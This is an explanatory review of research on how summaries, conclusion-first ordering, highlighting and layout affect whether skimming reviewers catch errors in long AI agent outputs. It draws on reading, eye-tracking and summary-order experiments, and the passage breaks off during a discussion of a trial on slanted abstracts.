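# Structuring AI outputs for reviewers who skim

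## The task of the hurried reviewer and how error detection is measured

A reviewer of AI work is a person who decides whether to accept, correct or reject an AI system's output. Many reviewers skim because the output is too long for the time they have. Designers can save them time by putting the conclusion first, adding a summary, highlighting passages, or changing the length and layout. These changes do not necessarily help reviewers catch mistakes, and that effect is harder to measure than time saved.

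Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a model that runs programs and edits files on its own over many steps, to merge two customer databases. The agent does work that would have taken a programmer a day, and returns the merged table, the code that produced it and a 6,000-word report. The employee in charge has ten minutes to accept or reject the work, enough to read less than half of the report. The agent treated any two records with the same email address as one customer, so couples who share an email address now share an account. The report describes this rule on its fifth page.

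Such cases have become ordinary. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by May 2026, 70.2% of individual users of the company's coding agent, Codex, had asked it at least once for work that would take a person more than an hour. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) put the share at 25.6% for work of more than eight hours. A model estimated those durations from a 0.1% sample of users, so the percentages are approximate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents inside the company that carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

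Many of these runs go wrong. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the evaluation group METR, rates agents by the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which METR predicts they will succeed half the time. Most of the tasks have answers that a computer can check. METR added more open-ended work in a November 2026 update, and models did worse where the work called for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. This weakness is a problem for reviewers, because work that can't be checked automatically most needs a human reader.

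Human reading has not sped up to match AI output. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, points out that code review once kept pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it, and that agents have ended this. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers and estimated that successive AI tools had raised the number of saved code changes by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, which fits human bottlenecks later in the process. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey,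 so its results should be read with some caution.

People usually don't watch the agent as it works, either. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely did, and on longer tasks they missed subtle errors because they scanned quickly. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and come back to review. Many then looked at the final result but not the record of steps. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, participants and the agent together got one of nine attempts wrong on one task, five of ten on another and ten of twelve on a third.

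The reviewer's approval is a check before use, so once the employee accepts the faulty table, the company switches to it. The approval can also become a training signal. Developers train a reward model to predict human approval and then use its scores to train another model, so an error that a hurried reviewer accepted can enter the training data as good work. Determining what models learn from such errors requires experiments.

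### One report, written in two ways

Here is the core of the agent's report in the order in which the work happened:

> The two customer tables hold 48,000 and 31,000 records. The tables follow different spelling rules for names, so the merge matched records on email address. It joined 9,200 pairs and left 69,800 records. All 212 tests pass. The company can switch to the new table tonight.

And here it is in a conclusion-first format, a layout that states the result or recommendation before the support for it:

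> The company can switch to the new customer table tonight. All 212 tests pass. The table holds 69,800 records after the merge joined 9,200 pairs. The merge matches records on email address because names follow different spelling rules.

Both versions contain the facts a reviewer needs. But someone who reads only the first two sentences will see the email matching in the chronological version, and a recommendation and a reassuring test result in the conclusion-first version.

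A summary is a short statement of a longer output, placed with it so that a reader can act without reading the rest. *Bottom Line Up Front* (2020), an essay on business writing, distinguishes a summary, which stands in for the whole document, from a bottom line, which gives only the point on which the writer wants a response. In practice people mix them up, and the conclusion-first version above is arguably both. A summary's omissions matter most for error detection. If the agent's summary omits the email matching, a reviewer who reads only the summary cannot catch the mistake, however alert they are.

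Highlighting uses colour, bold type or shading to mark parts of a text as deserving attention. Bold type on "matches records on email address" would draw the employee's attention to the flaw, while bold type on "All 212 tests pass" would draw it away. Length and layout cover how much text there is, whether it comes as paragraphs, lists or tables, and how the interface presents the reasoning trace (the steps towards an answer that a model shows to the user).

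### Where the conclusion-first convention comes from

"Bottom line up front" is an American military phrase. According to the legal writer Bryan Garner, the convention dates from the late 20th century, when leaders wanted documents that a busy commander could understand in one quick reading. The US Army's regulation on correspondence, quoted in *Bottom Line Up Front*, requires "putting the main point at the beginning of the correspondence". Business teachers gave the same advice. In *Introducing Professional Writing Skills to Future Naval Officers*, Booher and Waisanen (2008) trace this advice to researchers of the 1980s, who recommended putting the bottom line in or near the opening paragraph to cut reading time and improve comprehension.

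Newspapers have their own version, the inverted pyramid, which opens with who, what, where, when and why. According to a popular story, it began because reporters using the telegraph sent the main facts early in case the line went dead. Poynter (2003), the journalism institute, calls this a myth, since researchers have found many chronological stories in papers from the American Civil War. It favours the historian David Mindich's view that the form began with the coverage of Lincoln's death in 1865, though other historians dispute this.

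In *Bottom line up front*, an Air Force captain's advice to colleagues, Kendall (2012) lists as one merit of putting the main point first that a reader satisfied with the opening can skip the details. That is sensible when a commander trusts the staff officer who wrote the memo, but a reviewer's job is to find out whether the opening is true.

### Detection, misses, false alarms and accuracy

Four measures describe how well a reviewer does this job. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs, or of planted errors, that the reviewer flags. The miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts, so it equals one minus the detection rate. Some papers call the miss rate the "false positive rate", which can be confusing. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags as wrong. Overall accuracy is the share of all decisions, both acceptances and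 flags, that are correct.

Suppose an agent produces 100 outputs and 10 of them are wrong. A reviewer flags 7 of the 10 wrong ones and 9 of the 90 correct ones. The detection rate is 70%, the miss rate 30% and the false alarm rate 10%. The reviewer has made 7 + 81 = 88 right decisions, for an accuracy of 88%. Approving all 100 outputs unread would give a higher accuracy, 90%, but a detection rate of 0%.

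The algebra shows how this happens. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. Then

accuracy = pD + (1 − p)(1 − F),

while approving everything scores 1 − p. The reviewer comes out ahead only if pD is greater than (1 − p)F. With one output in ten wrong, D has to be more than nine times F, and here it is seven times. If 20 of the 100 outputs were wrong, the same reviewer, no more careful than before, would score 86% against 80% for blanket approval. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on how often the agent errs, which has nothing to do with the reviewer's skill or the format of the report.

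The review in the example was worthwhile. It reduced the number of wrong outputs accepted from ten to three, but it also sent back nine good ones. Leaving out the reviewer's time, that trade is worthwhile if accepting a wrong output does more than 9/7, or about 1.3, times as much harm as rejecting a good one, and a botched customer database does far more harm than that.

Now suppose the company adds a polished summary to every output, and the reviewer becomes more trusting and flags only 4 wrong outputs and 2 correct ones. Accuracy rises to 92% but detection falls to 40%, so researchers who reported only accuracy would recommend the summary.

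| Reviewer (100 outputs, 10 wrong) | Wrong ones flagged | Correct ones flagged | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Reads the plain report | 7 | 9 | 70% | 10% | 88% |
| Reads the polished summary | 4 | 2 | 40% | 2% | 92% |
| Flags everything | 10 | 90 | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The bottom row shows why the detection rate is also not enough on its own. A format that only makes reviewers more suspicious raises both detections and false alarms, so a useful experiment reports both.

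All four measures require someone to know which outputs are wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, recommends slipping known-bad outputs into the stream that reviewers approve and counting how many they catch. For real past cases, it recommends first establishing the right answer with enough time and resources, then comparing it with what reviewers catch under a normal workload. The workload matters because an unhurried volunteer's detection rate is a poor guide to how many errors an employee with ten minutes will catch. The framework also lists training data for AI systems among the possible benefits.

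Studies of format often measure outcomes that are much easier to collect than error detection. Booher and Waisanen describe two experiments on direct, conclusion-first business prose. One measured reading time, comprehension and the need to reread. The other found that more army officers did what a memo told them to do when it was written in the direct style. A commander wants compliance, but a reviewer should not comply with a memo that recommends a faulty database. Preference and trust are also poor measures of error detection, since readers may like a format and believe what it presents whether or not the content is right. So is memory, since a person can remember a report's main point perfectly and never notice that it is false.

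### Anchoring and over-reliance

Anchoring is the influence of information seen first on a later judgement. An employee who has just read that the company can switch tonight sees the email matching as a detail of a finished job, while someone who reads about it before any verdict may stop to wonder about shared addresses. In research on business writing, a similar effect is considered a benefit. An early bottom line gives readers a mental model that "constrains meaning", a phrase Booher and Waisanen take from earlier work, and so spares them from drawing inferences. But a checker's job is to draw inferences. Anchoring differs from satisficing, in which people read a passage until it stops yielding enough new information and then jump ahead, but both can lead a reviewer to accept the same error. A record of the final decision doesn't show whether the reviewer never reached the fifth page or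 read it and dismissed it.

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong AI output when the reviewer could have found the error. Many papers drop the last condition. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), for instance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice. The condition matters because some errors can't be identified from the output alone. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found such errors in *From Review to Reuse*, where 20 regular users of agents reviewed finished runs that contained errors. Checks succeeded mainly when people compared several sources of evidence. If a reviewer misses an error that the report gave them no way to find, the problem is the report rather than over-reliance.

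Over-reliance is also hard to measure. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three tests. Reliance may be excessive if people accept outputs more often than the system is right, or if they accept wrong suggestions more often than correct ones. Neither test flags the reviewer in the example, who accepted 84 of 100 outputs from a system that is right 90 times in 100, and who accepted 30% of the wrong outputs and 90% of the correct ones. Three wrong outputs still got through. Under the third test, reliance may be excessive if people are more likely to accept wrong advice when they would have been right alone than to accept correct advice when they would have been wrong alone. This test is the most informative because acceptance alone does not separate reliance from cases where a person's own judgement happens to agree with the AI, a problem that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance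 to build human-compatible AI* (2025) raises. Researchers can apply it by recording people's own answers before they see the advice, as in the scheme that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes. They can't do this for a day's work from an agent, because nobody merges the databases by hand first, so planted errors are the practical substitute.

### What each kind of study can show

Reading experiments mostly measure comprehension, recall and reading time, and participants rarely have to judge whether the text is correct. But the experiments can show which parts of a text a hurried reader takes in, and a reader won't catch an error in a part they miss.

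Experiments with AI answers measure whether people accept them. If a study reports acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, readers can calculate the miss rate and the false alarm rate. If it reports only the joint accuracy of person and machine, a good score can hide how often people accept wrong answers in polished summaries. Code-review experiments come closest to the reviewer's real task, because researchers can plant defects and count how many of them participants find. However, participants usually know they are looking for bugs, while an employee with ten minutes may be looking for a reason to approve the work.

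Pull requests, which are proposed code changes submitted with a written description for review before merging, show how busy people review work on the job. They record what reviewers merged and how long it took, but usually not the errors reviewers missed. Training experiments measure how a model's outputs change when it is trained to win human approval. They provide evidence about error detection only if someone independently checks whether the approved answers were right.

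Most of this evidence shares a weakness. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all the empirical work on oversight it draws on predates agents that carry out long tasks. A programmer can read all of a suggested function before accepting or rejecting it, but the employee with the 6,000-word report cannot read all of the report.

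## Laboratory studies of how people skim

An employee with ten minutes to read a 6,000-word report has to choose what to skip before knowing what is in it. Psychologists have studied this problem for decades, usually by giving students an article, too little time to read it and a memory test afterwards. More recently, researchers have tracked eye and mouse movements as people read answers from AI models.

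### How satisficing works

The idea that skimmers satisfice comes from research on foraging, where an animal has to decide when to give up on one patch of food and move to another. Duggan and Payne (2009), in *Text Skimming*, describe how it might work for readers:

1. The reader starts at the beginning of a passage. This is probably a paragraph, since paragraphs usually cover one topic and their openings are easy to spot.
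2. While reading, they keep a rough sense of how quickly they are learning something useful.
3. When that rate drops below the minimum they will accept, they stop and jump to the start of the next paragraph.
4. The less time they have, the higher they set the minimum, so they leave sooner.

If G(t) is the useful information gained after t seconds in a paragraph, the reader leaves once G′(t) < θ, where θ is the minimum rate of gain the reader will accept. Suppose a reader wants at least two units of information from each sentence, and a paragraph's four sentences provide 5, 3, 1 and 6. The reader leaves after the third sentence and misses the fourth, which is the most informative. Duggan and Payne admit that nobody knows how readers measure information gain, so the account predicts the general pattern of skimming better than it predicts what a particular person will skip.

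The rule leads skimmers to read the beginnings of paragraphs more than the ends, because they start every paragraph but finish only some. Skimmers also favour the tops of pages and the early pages of documents, which is harder to explain. Duggan and Payne suggest that later text often repeats earlier text, and that writers put important material first, so readers gain less as a document goes on. Readers may also judge a whole page while they judge its paragraphs, and lose patience with the rest of the page after a dull paragraph. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments did not test them.

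Some evidence suggests that people adapt this strategy to their situation. In an earlier experiment, Will Reader and Stephen Payne gave people 15 minutes to study four texts about the heart before writing an essay. Those who already knew more spent more of their time on the harder texts, although they could judge difficulty only from the texts themselves. Wilkinson, Reader and Payne found that satisficing was the most common way to divide time among texts. People favoured easier texts when they had less time and moved towards harder ones when the learning goal was more demanding. A hurried reviewer may therefore favour the easy parts of a report unless the task gives them a reason to read the hard parts.

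### Skimming compared with reading half the text

Duggan and Payne ran four experiments, each with 32 students. They split two *Scientific American* articles, one on hypnosis and one on attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), into 11 pages with headings. Each article was a little over 3,000 words long, and students had just over five minutes to read it. Finishing would have required reading 600 words a minute. At a normal speed of about 225, they had time for less than half. The employee is in much the same position, because ten minutes of reading at 225 words a minute covers 38% of the report.

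Each student skimmed one article and read part of the other at normal speed (in the first experiment, the first or second half). The students then judged 54 statements about each article as true or false, and half were false. The statements covered important ideas, details, and inferences that a reader could draw from the text. One true statement was that similar rates of ADHD in identical twins do not seem to come purely from their environment, and the false version was that they do.

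Duggan and Payne scored the answers with a standard measure of how well people tell true statements from false ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Here H is the share of true statements a person accepts, F is the share of false statements they accept, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means the person can't tell true statements from false ones. Psychologists call F the false alarm rate, although a reviewer who accepts a false statement has missed an error.

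The table gives the average d′ for skimming first and for the comparison second.

| What skimming was compared with | Important ideas | Details | Inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the article (Experiment 1) | 1.67 v 1.13 | 0.92 v 0.86 | 1.38 v 1.21 |
| First half of every paragraph (Experiment 2) | 1.42 v 1.27 | 0.85 v 0.83 | 1.36 v 1.32 |
| Second half of every paragraph (Experiment 2) | 1.42 v 1.21 | 0.85 v 0.61 | 1.36 v 1.31 |
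| Half of a website with few links (Experiment 3A) | 1.19 v 1.22 | 0.67 v 0.76 | 1.06 v 1.19 |
| Half of a website with more links (Experiment 3B) | 1.44 v 1.05 | 0.65 v 0.89 | 1.09 v 0.96 |

Skimming helped significantly with important ideas in Experiments 1 and 3B. It never reliably helped with details or inferences.

In Experiment 2, rows of Xs hid half of every paragraph, and students who read the visible halves did about as well as students who skimmed freely. The benefit of skimming in Experiment 1 may therefore have come mainly from covering the whole article, half of which the comparison group never saw, rather than from skill. Duggan and Payne had also expected the first halves of paragraphs to be more useful than the second halves, but found no reliable difference. However, they had spread the tested ideas and details evenly between the halves, so the test gave no extra credit for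 reading the first halves.

Eye tracking showed that skimmers often glanced across a whole page before starting to read. They then spent more time per word on the first half of each paragraph than on the second, more on paragraphs near the top of the page than on lower ones, and longer on early pages than on late ones. Running out of time explains some of this, since students who read straight through half the text showed the same pattern across pages. Most skimmers went through the pages in order and seldom went back. The order of files in a code review could matter for the same reason.

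*Skim reading by satisficing* (Duggan and Payne, 2011), a later analysis of the same eye-tracking data, concluded that readers directed their attention to the most important information and that this improved their memory of the text. So skimmers probably have some ability to pick out what is important, although Experiment 2 suggests that this adds little benefit beyond sampling every paragraph.

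The website experiments are relevant to agents that return a folder of linked files instead of one document. In Experiment 3A, students could move only up and down a hierarchy of pages, so they had to go back through the page above to reach a neighbouring page, and the benefit of skimming disappeared. In Experiment 3B, links connected the pages within each topic and led on to the next topic, and the benefit returned. Students opened about nine of the 11 pages in both versions, so awkward navigation seems to have reduced their understanding without reducing how many pages they opened.

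### Masson's more sceptical result

In four experiments with texts of 400 to 1,000 words, the psychologist Michael Masson found in 1982 that faster reading reduced recognition of important statements about as much as it reduced recognition of unimportant statements and inferences. When reading faster, people took longer to judge unimportant statements but not important ones. Masson suggested that skimmers can't visually pick out important passages but think harder about important material once they have read it. Later studies by other researchers, with texts of 100 to 500 words, also found little evidence of effective skimming, as did Duggan and Payne's *How much do we understand when skim reading?* (2006), which replicated and extended Masson's work.

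Duggan and Payne objected in 2009 that the texts in these studies were short and had little structure, which left readers few clues about what they could safely skip. They also objected that the statistics were hard to interpret, because if the d′ scale is uneven, equal drops from different starting points need not mean equal losses of memory. After normal reading in one of Masson's experiments, for example, d′ was about 2.2 for important statements and 1.8 for unimportant ones. Duggan and Payne's own design avoided this problem by holding the time fixed and varying only whether readers could choose what to read.

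The objections are reasonable, but the two studies also answer different questions. Masson asked whether hurrying does less damage to important content than to the rest, and found that it does not. Duggan and Payne asked whether someone already short of time should skim or read half, and found that skimming is sometimes better. Masson's finding is more relevant to a manager deciding whether to give a reviewer ten minutes or thirty, while Duggan and Payne's is somewhat reassuring for reviewers who have only ten.

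Masson later co-wrote *So much to read, so little time*, a review of speed-reading research, with Rayner, Schotter and colleagues. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Speed Reading Promises Are Too Good to Be True, Scientists Find*, skimming can be effective when a reader wants only the gist. People who claim to speed-read well generally know a lot about the topic already.

### What this implies for catching errors

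A reviewer often needs more than the gist. In the customer database example, the gist of the agent's report is that the merge worked, but the flaw is a detail about email addresses on the fifth page. Skimmers recognised details worst in all four of Duggan and Payne's experiments. They accepted 34% to 43% of false details, compared with 28% to 39% of false statements about important ideas. The rate was higher for details in every experiment, though the researchers did not test that difference separately.

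Even the benefit for important ideas looks weaker from a reviewer's point of view. In Experiment 1, skimmers accepted 83% of the true important statements and students who read half accepted 67%, but the two groups accepted almost the same share of the false ones, 28% and 29%. Skimming made people better at telling true from false but also readier to answer "true", and for false statements the two effects cancelled out. This bias towards "true" appeared again in Experiment 3A, though not reliably in the other two. The 2006 study found a similar bias, in which skimmers tended to interpret complicated information as consistent with the text.

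Skimmers are more likely to miss an error in how two statements relate, such as a contradiction, because they have to read both statements to notice it. If a reviewer reads a random 40% of a report's sentences, they have a 40% chance of reading any given sentence but only a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) of reading both halves of a contradiction. Real skimmers don't choose sentences at random, so the chance would be higher for two sentences that open paragraphs and lower for two that end them.

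These conclusions are inferred from memory tests, though. The articles contained no planted errors, and the students had to answer without the text, while a reviewer can look back at it. Skimming didn't reliably improve memory for inferences, but skimmers still scored much higher on inferences than on details. Someone looking for mistakes may also find different sentences informative. For example, an odd rule about email addresses could hold a suspicious reader's attention when a student preparing for a memory test would move on.

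### How people read AI answers

AI answers are often shorter than science magazine articles, and people read them on a screen while deciding what to ask next. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded this kind of reading in a dataset called IFLLM. It covers 1,336 multi-turn question-and-answer tasks completed by 59 crowd workers. The workers chose topics they wanted to know more about, asked an AI model at least three questions and rated the answers. In about half of the tasks, they compared answers from two models side by side. The website used a webcam to estimate where they were looking, and logged gaze and mouse position about ten times a second.

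People focused mostly on the early part of the answers. They reached the end of short answers quickly and then reread. With longer answers, they spent more of their time near the start and advanced more slowly. When two answers appeared side by side, people focused on the opening words of the right-hand answer, but around the end of the first line and the start of the next few lines in the left-hand answer. They also read the left-hand answer faster.

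People varied widely around these averages. Some read steadily to the end, others stopped partway and went back, and some barely read the answer at all. Chang and colleagues had already excluded 24 workers based on how much of the text they looked at and how well they summarised the conversation, so the original group probably included more people who hardly read. However, paid crowd workers have less at stake than an employee approving a database. Webcam tracking is also imprecise, and 27 people did 80% of the tasks, so the exact proportions may not apply to other readers.

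Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eyes of 24 people with at least a master's degree as they rated pairs of AI answers and chose the better one. The answers averaged only 58 words, yet the participants' eyes did not stop on about half of the words. Readers skip many short words in ordinary reading too, so the participants did not necessarily miss half of the content. For the same reason, eye tracking can't show whether someone noticed a small word such as "not".

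In OASST-ETC, people spent slightly more time per word on the answers labelled as worse. In IFLLM, people tended to spend more time on the answer they liked, but IFLLM measured time on the whole answer, which grows when a person reads further. Reading time alone is a poor sign of careful checking, since reviewers may slow down because they are struggling with a sentence or keep reading because they are enjoying the answer.

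People can fail to take in facts from a text they helped write. Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *TraceMind*, had 62 people use an AI model to write an announcement or a recruitment post, which took about 22 minutes on average. Participants then answered multiple-choice questions about facts in their own final drafts and got 74% of 1,187 right. Each question had four options, so if participants guessed at random whenever they didn't know, they knew about 66% of the facts. Going back to a fact, revising it or checking it against the chat was a useful sign that a participant had taken it in. The study tested whether participants could recognize facts from their drafts, not whether they could find errors.

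### Training on mouse and eye movements

Chang and colleagues also built a reward model from the reading traces. They measured how long a person looked at each answer and how far into it they got, among other features, and fed these to a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. On 695 side-by-side comparisons, the random forest predicted the preferred answer 64% of the time, while reward models given only the text were right about 55% of the time, barely above chance. People who read further into an answer were more likely to prefer it.

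The 64% is probably somewhat too high, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features using the whole dataset, including the comparisons on which they later tested the model. A version that kept every feature scored 61%, though that may be too low, since useless features can hurt accuracy.

The predicted preferences were then used to train eight small language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected answers less likely. To compare each model before and after DPO, GPT-4.1 mini scored answers to 300 questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

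| Source of the preferences | Accuracy of the reward model | Average gain in score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| People's stated preferences | – | 0.11 |
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| Mouse without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |

The best result came from mouse movements without gaze, even though adding gaze made the reward model more accurate. Chang and colleagues suspect that the model with gaze data had fitted noise from the webcams. Mouse movements were especially informative for long answers, where people have to move the mouse to scroll. Stated preferences did poorly partly because they lacked the confidence scores that came with the predicted preferences and that the training could use.

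These gains are all small on a ten-point scale, and another AI model assigned the scores. Crowd workers also looked up claims from one model's answers to 30 questions. After training with the 64% reward model, its answers got significantly higher overall ratings, but the improvement in factual accuracy was not statistically significant. This kind of training rewards answers that people keep reading. Continued reading is a form of approval and may have little to do with whether the answers are right.

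### Fading the less important words

Designers can try to make skimming safer. In *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents*, Gu, Arawjo and colleagues (2024) object to summaries because readers can't notice an omission without reading the original. Their alternative, GP-TSM, keeps the whole text and shows the less important words in lighter shades of grey.

The shades come from repeated shortening. GPT-4 produces eight candidate versions of a paragraph by deleting words that add little. A program restores any words GPT-4 changed and removes any it added, then scores each version on closeness to the original meaning, length, grammar and how little GPT-4 had paraphrased. The best version goes through another round, and this repeats until GPT-4 makes no more cuts. Words deleted in the first round appear lightest. The darkest words can still be read as grammatical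 sentences, so a skimmer can read them alone and turn to the grey text for detail.

Gu and colleagues tested GP-TSM on 18 people with passages from the GRE, a graduate admissions test. Each passage had about 450 words and four comprehension questions. With GP-TSM, people finished in 8.1 minutes on average, compared with 9.3 minutes for plain text, and answered significantly more questions correctly. A simpler method that faded common words and kept rare ones dark produced lower scores than plain text, although it faded a similar share of the words. Emphasizing the wrong words can therefore reduce comprehension.

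The GRE questions tested whether people understood a passage, and none required them to find a mistake in it. Many participants read the dark text first, then returned to the grey parts relevant to the questions. A reviewer has no such questions to guide them back. If GPT-4 treats "matches records on email address" as a minor detail, the flaw in the customer database will appear in pale grey, visible but easy to miss. One participant complained that GP-TSM sometimes faded transition words, which made the logic between sentences harder to follow.

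*Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025), an interview study of legal experts, included GP-TSM. Several experts liked the tool, and one who spends much of their working life skimming documents found it "quite useful". But many feared missing modifiers, cross-references and other small words that can change the meaning of a clause. One lawyer called it "totally useless" because a lawyer has to read every word and even a comma can matter.

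## Experiments that put the conclusion or a summary first

For decades, writers have followed the advice to put the main point first, but few researchers have tested whether it helps readers judge what they read. Two experiments on business writing came close to testing this, one with naval officers and one inside a federal agency. More recent experiments showed people an AI summary or answer before, after or alongside the material they needed to judge it.

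### Direct business writing

In *An Analysis of Communication Efficiency Between High-Impact and Bureaucratic Written Communication*, Suchan and Colucci (1989) compared how 262 naval officers read a direct, conclusion-first style and a bureaucratic one. The officers read the direct style 17 to 23% faster and understood it better. Reading a fifth faster would help the employee with the 6,000-word report only a little, since they would cover about 45% of it in ten minutes instead of 38%.

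The direct style also changed layout, sentences and wording, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from order. Suchan (1989), in *Investigative Report Writing*, reviewed about 120 background checks on people who needed security clearances and found a wide range of faults that a change of style could fix. Many of the reports had paragraphs more than a page long, few headings, hardly any lists or bold type, convoluted sentences, passive verbs and abstract words. Only one fault, opening long sections without a preview of their main points, was about what comes first.

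In research that Suchan reviews, Frase found that splitting sentences into lists raised reading speed by 18%, about as much as the direct style as a whole did for the naval officers. Kieras found that an opening outline and topic sentences made people read faster and remember more. Order probably contributes something to the direct style's gain, but layout could account for most of it.

The officials who read the background checks had more cases every year, no more staff, and a rule that no error was acceptable. Investigators used standard paragraphs for routine information, which the officials learned to recognise and skim so they could get to sections that looked damaging. This saved time, but an official who skims a paragraph because it looks routine is unlikely to notice if it contains something unusual. Reviewers could skim a sentence such as "All 212 tests pass" in an agent's report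 for the same reason.

The field study called for experiments on reading speed, comprehension and the quality of decisions. *The Effect of High-Impact Writing on Decision Making* (Suchan, 1998) tested the quality of decisions in a medium-sized federal agency. Some readers evaluated reports written in the direct style, and others the same reports in the agency's usual bureaucratic style. The direct style did not lead to significantly better decisions.

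Suchan attributes the result to the setting. The readers had firm ideas about their role, what a report should look like and how people in the agency wrote, and their job design and the agency's structure reinforced these ideas. The direct reports struck them as abnormal, which distracted them from the content. Suchan and Dulek (1990), in *A Reassessment of Clarity in Written Managerial Communications*, had already argued that whether people find writing effective depends on their organisation's language customs.

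This explanation is plausible and rests on qualitative evidence from the readers, but it came after the result. A good test would let people get used to the new format first. A simpler possibility is that these readers' decisions didn't depend much on how quickly or easily they read. A non-significant result also can't rule out a small benefit.

### AI summaries before and after their sources

Online shops now put an AI summary above the customer reviews it condenses. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that position matters in an experiment with 278 people and a preregistered main analysis. Each person considered buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. They rated each product three times on five-point scales, first after reading the seller's description, then after seeing either an AI summary or four customer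 reviews, and again after seeing the other one.

The summaries came in a positive and a negative version. The researchers reversed the judgements in Amazon's real summary by hand, changing a fast autofocus to a slow one, for example, and left everything else the same. The reviews were also either all positive or all negative. Every participant saw all four combinations of summary and reviews, so the two contradicted each other for half of the products.

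Wang and colleagues measured a source's influence as the change in a rating right after the source appeared, counting changes in the source's direction as positive. On average, a summary moved attitudes to a product by 0.64 points. The table gives the shift for each version and position, calculated from the published regression for someone with an average earlier rating.

| Shift in attitude towards the summary's view (points) | Summary before reviews | Summary after reviews |
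|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Positive summary | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Average of the two | 0.89 | 0.39 |

A summary moved people's judgement more than twice as far when they saw it before the reviews as when they saw it after. Reviews had about the same influence in either position, according to an analysis the researchers had not planned. They conclude that the source people see first anchors their judgement and that only reviews can overcome this anchoring.

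The first half of that conclusion needs some care, because a summary's immediate effect on a rating differs from its effect on the final rating. People who saw the summary first still had the reviews to read, and the reviews moved their ratings much further when the two conflicted. The regression estimates this extra movement at 0.67 points, averaged across both orders. It can only have happened when the reviews came second, so it was about 1.34 points in that order. Only half of the pairs conflicted, so the reviews reduced the summary's effect by about 0.67 points on average. An early summary therefore has a lasting effect of 0.89 − 0.67 = 0.22 points, compared with 0.39 for a late summary.

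The calculation is rough, and the gap between 0.22 and 0.39 could be chance. But it suggests that people who read everything ended up no closer to the summary when they saw it first. Skimmers, who stop after the summary, keep the full 0.89.

Participants were also poor judges of what had influenced them. The summary had more influence than the reviews on roughly 28% of ratings, but people ranked it as more helpful only 16% of the time. Asking reviewers whether a summary influenced them is therefore an unreliable way to find out.

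Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, found a much smaller effect of position. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of 12 search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four results covered benefits, four covered harms and four were neutral. Some people also saw a 100-word AI summary, at the top or in the middle of the page, that covered only the benefits or only the harms. The summary contained only information already in the results.

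The one-sided summaries shifted attitudes by 0.38 points towards the benefits or 0.40 points towards the harms on a six-point scale, about a quarter of a standard deviation each way. Moving a summary from the middle to the top added 0.26 points to the shift towards harms and 0.15 to the shift towards benefits, but only the increase for harms was significant on its own. Position had no significant effect on what people intended to do, which policies they supported, or how much they trusted the summary.

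The experiments probably had different results because shoppers had to give a rating before they could see the second source, whereas people looking at a search page could read it in any order. An agent's report is more like the search page. Xu and colleagues also found that summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew less about the topic, which is a concern when companies ask employees to approve work outside their expertise. However, participants couldn't click on the search results, and the typical participant finished the whole study in under five minutes.

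Neither experiment asked people to find a mistake, but in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to tell true claims from false ones. Participants had the help of two AI explanations, one about the claim's wording and one about its social context, such as who had shared it. The order of the explanations affected accuracy for claims about COVID-19 but not for political claims. When the two explanations contradicted each other, people did no better than with no explanation. Order effects evidently vary with the subject, so a result from shopping or search may not carry over to software or research.

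### Slanted summaries and expert readers

In a randomised trial called SPIIN, Boutron and colleagues (2014) tested whether misleading summaries sway experts. They took abstracts, the summaries at the top of scientific papers, from cancer trials. The abstracts' conclusions made the treatment sound beneficial even though the main result was not statistically significant, which researchers call spin. The team rewrote the abstracts without spin and randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one version or the other.

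Clinicians who read an abstract with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). They also rated the trial as less rigorous and were more interested in reading the full paper. They seem to have been somewhat suspicious of the research but still thought better of the treatment. Their interest in the full paper is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show that they would read it.

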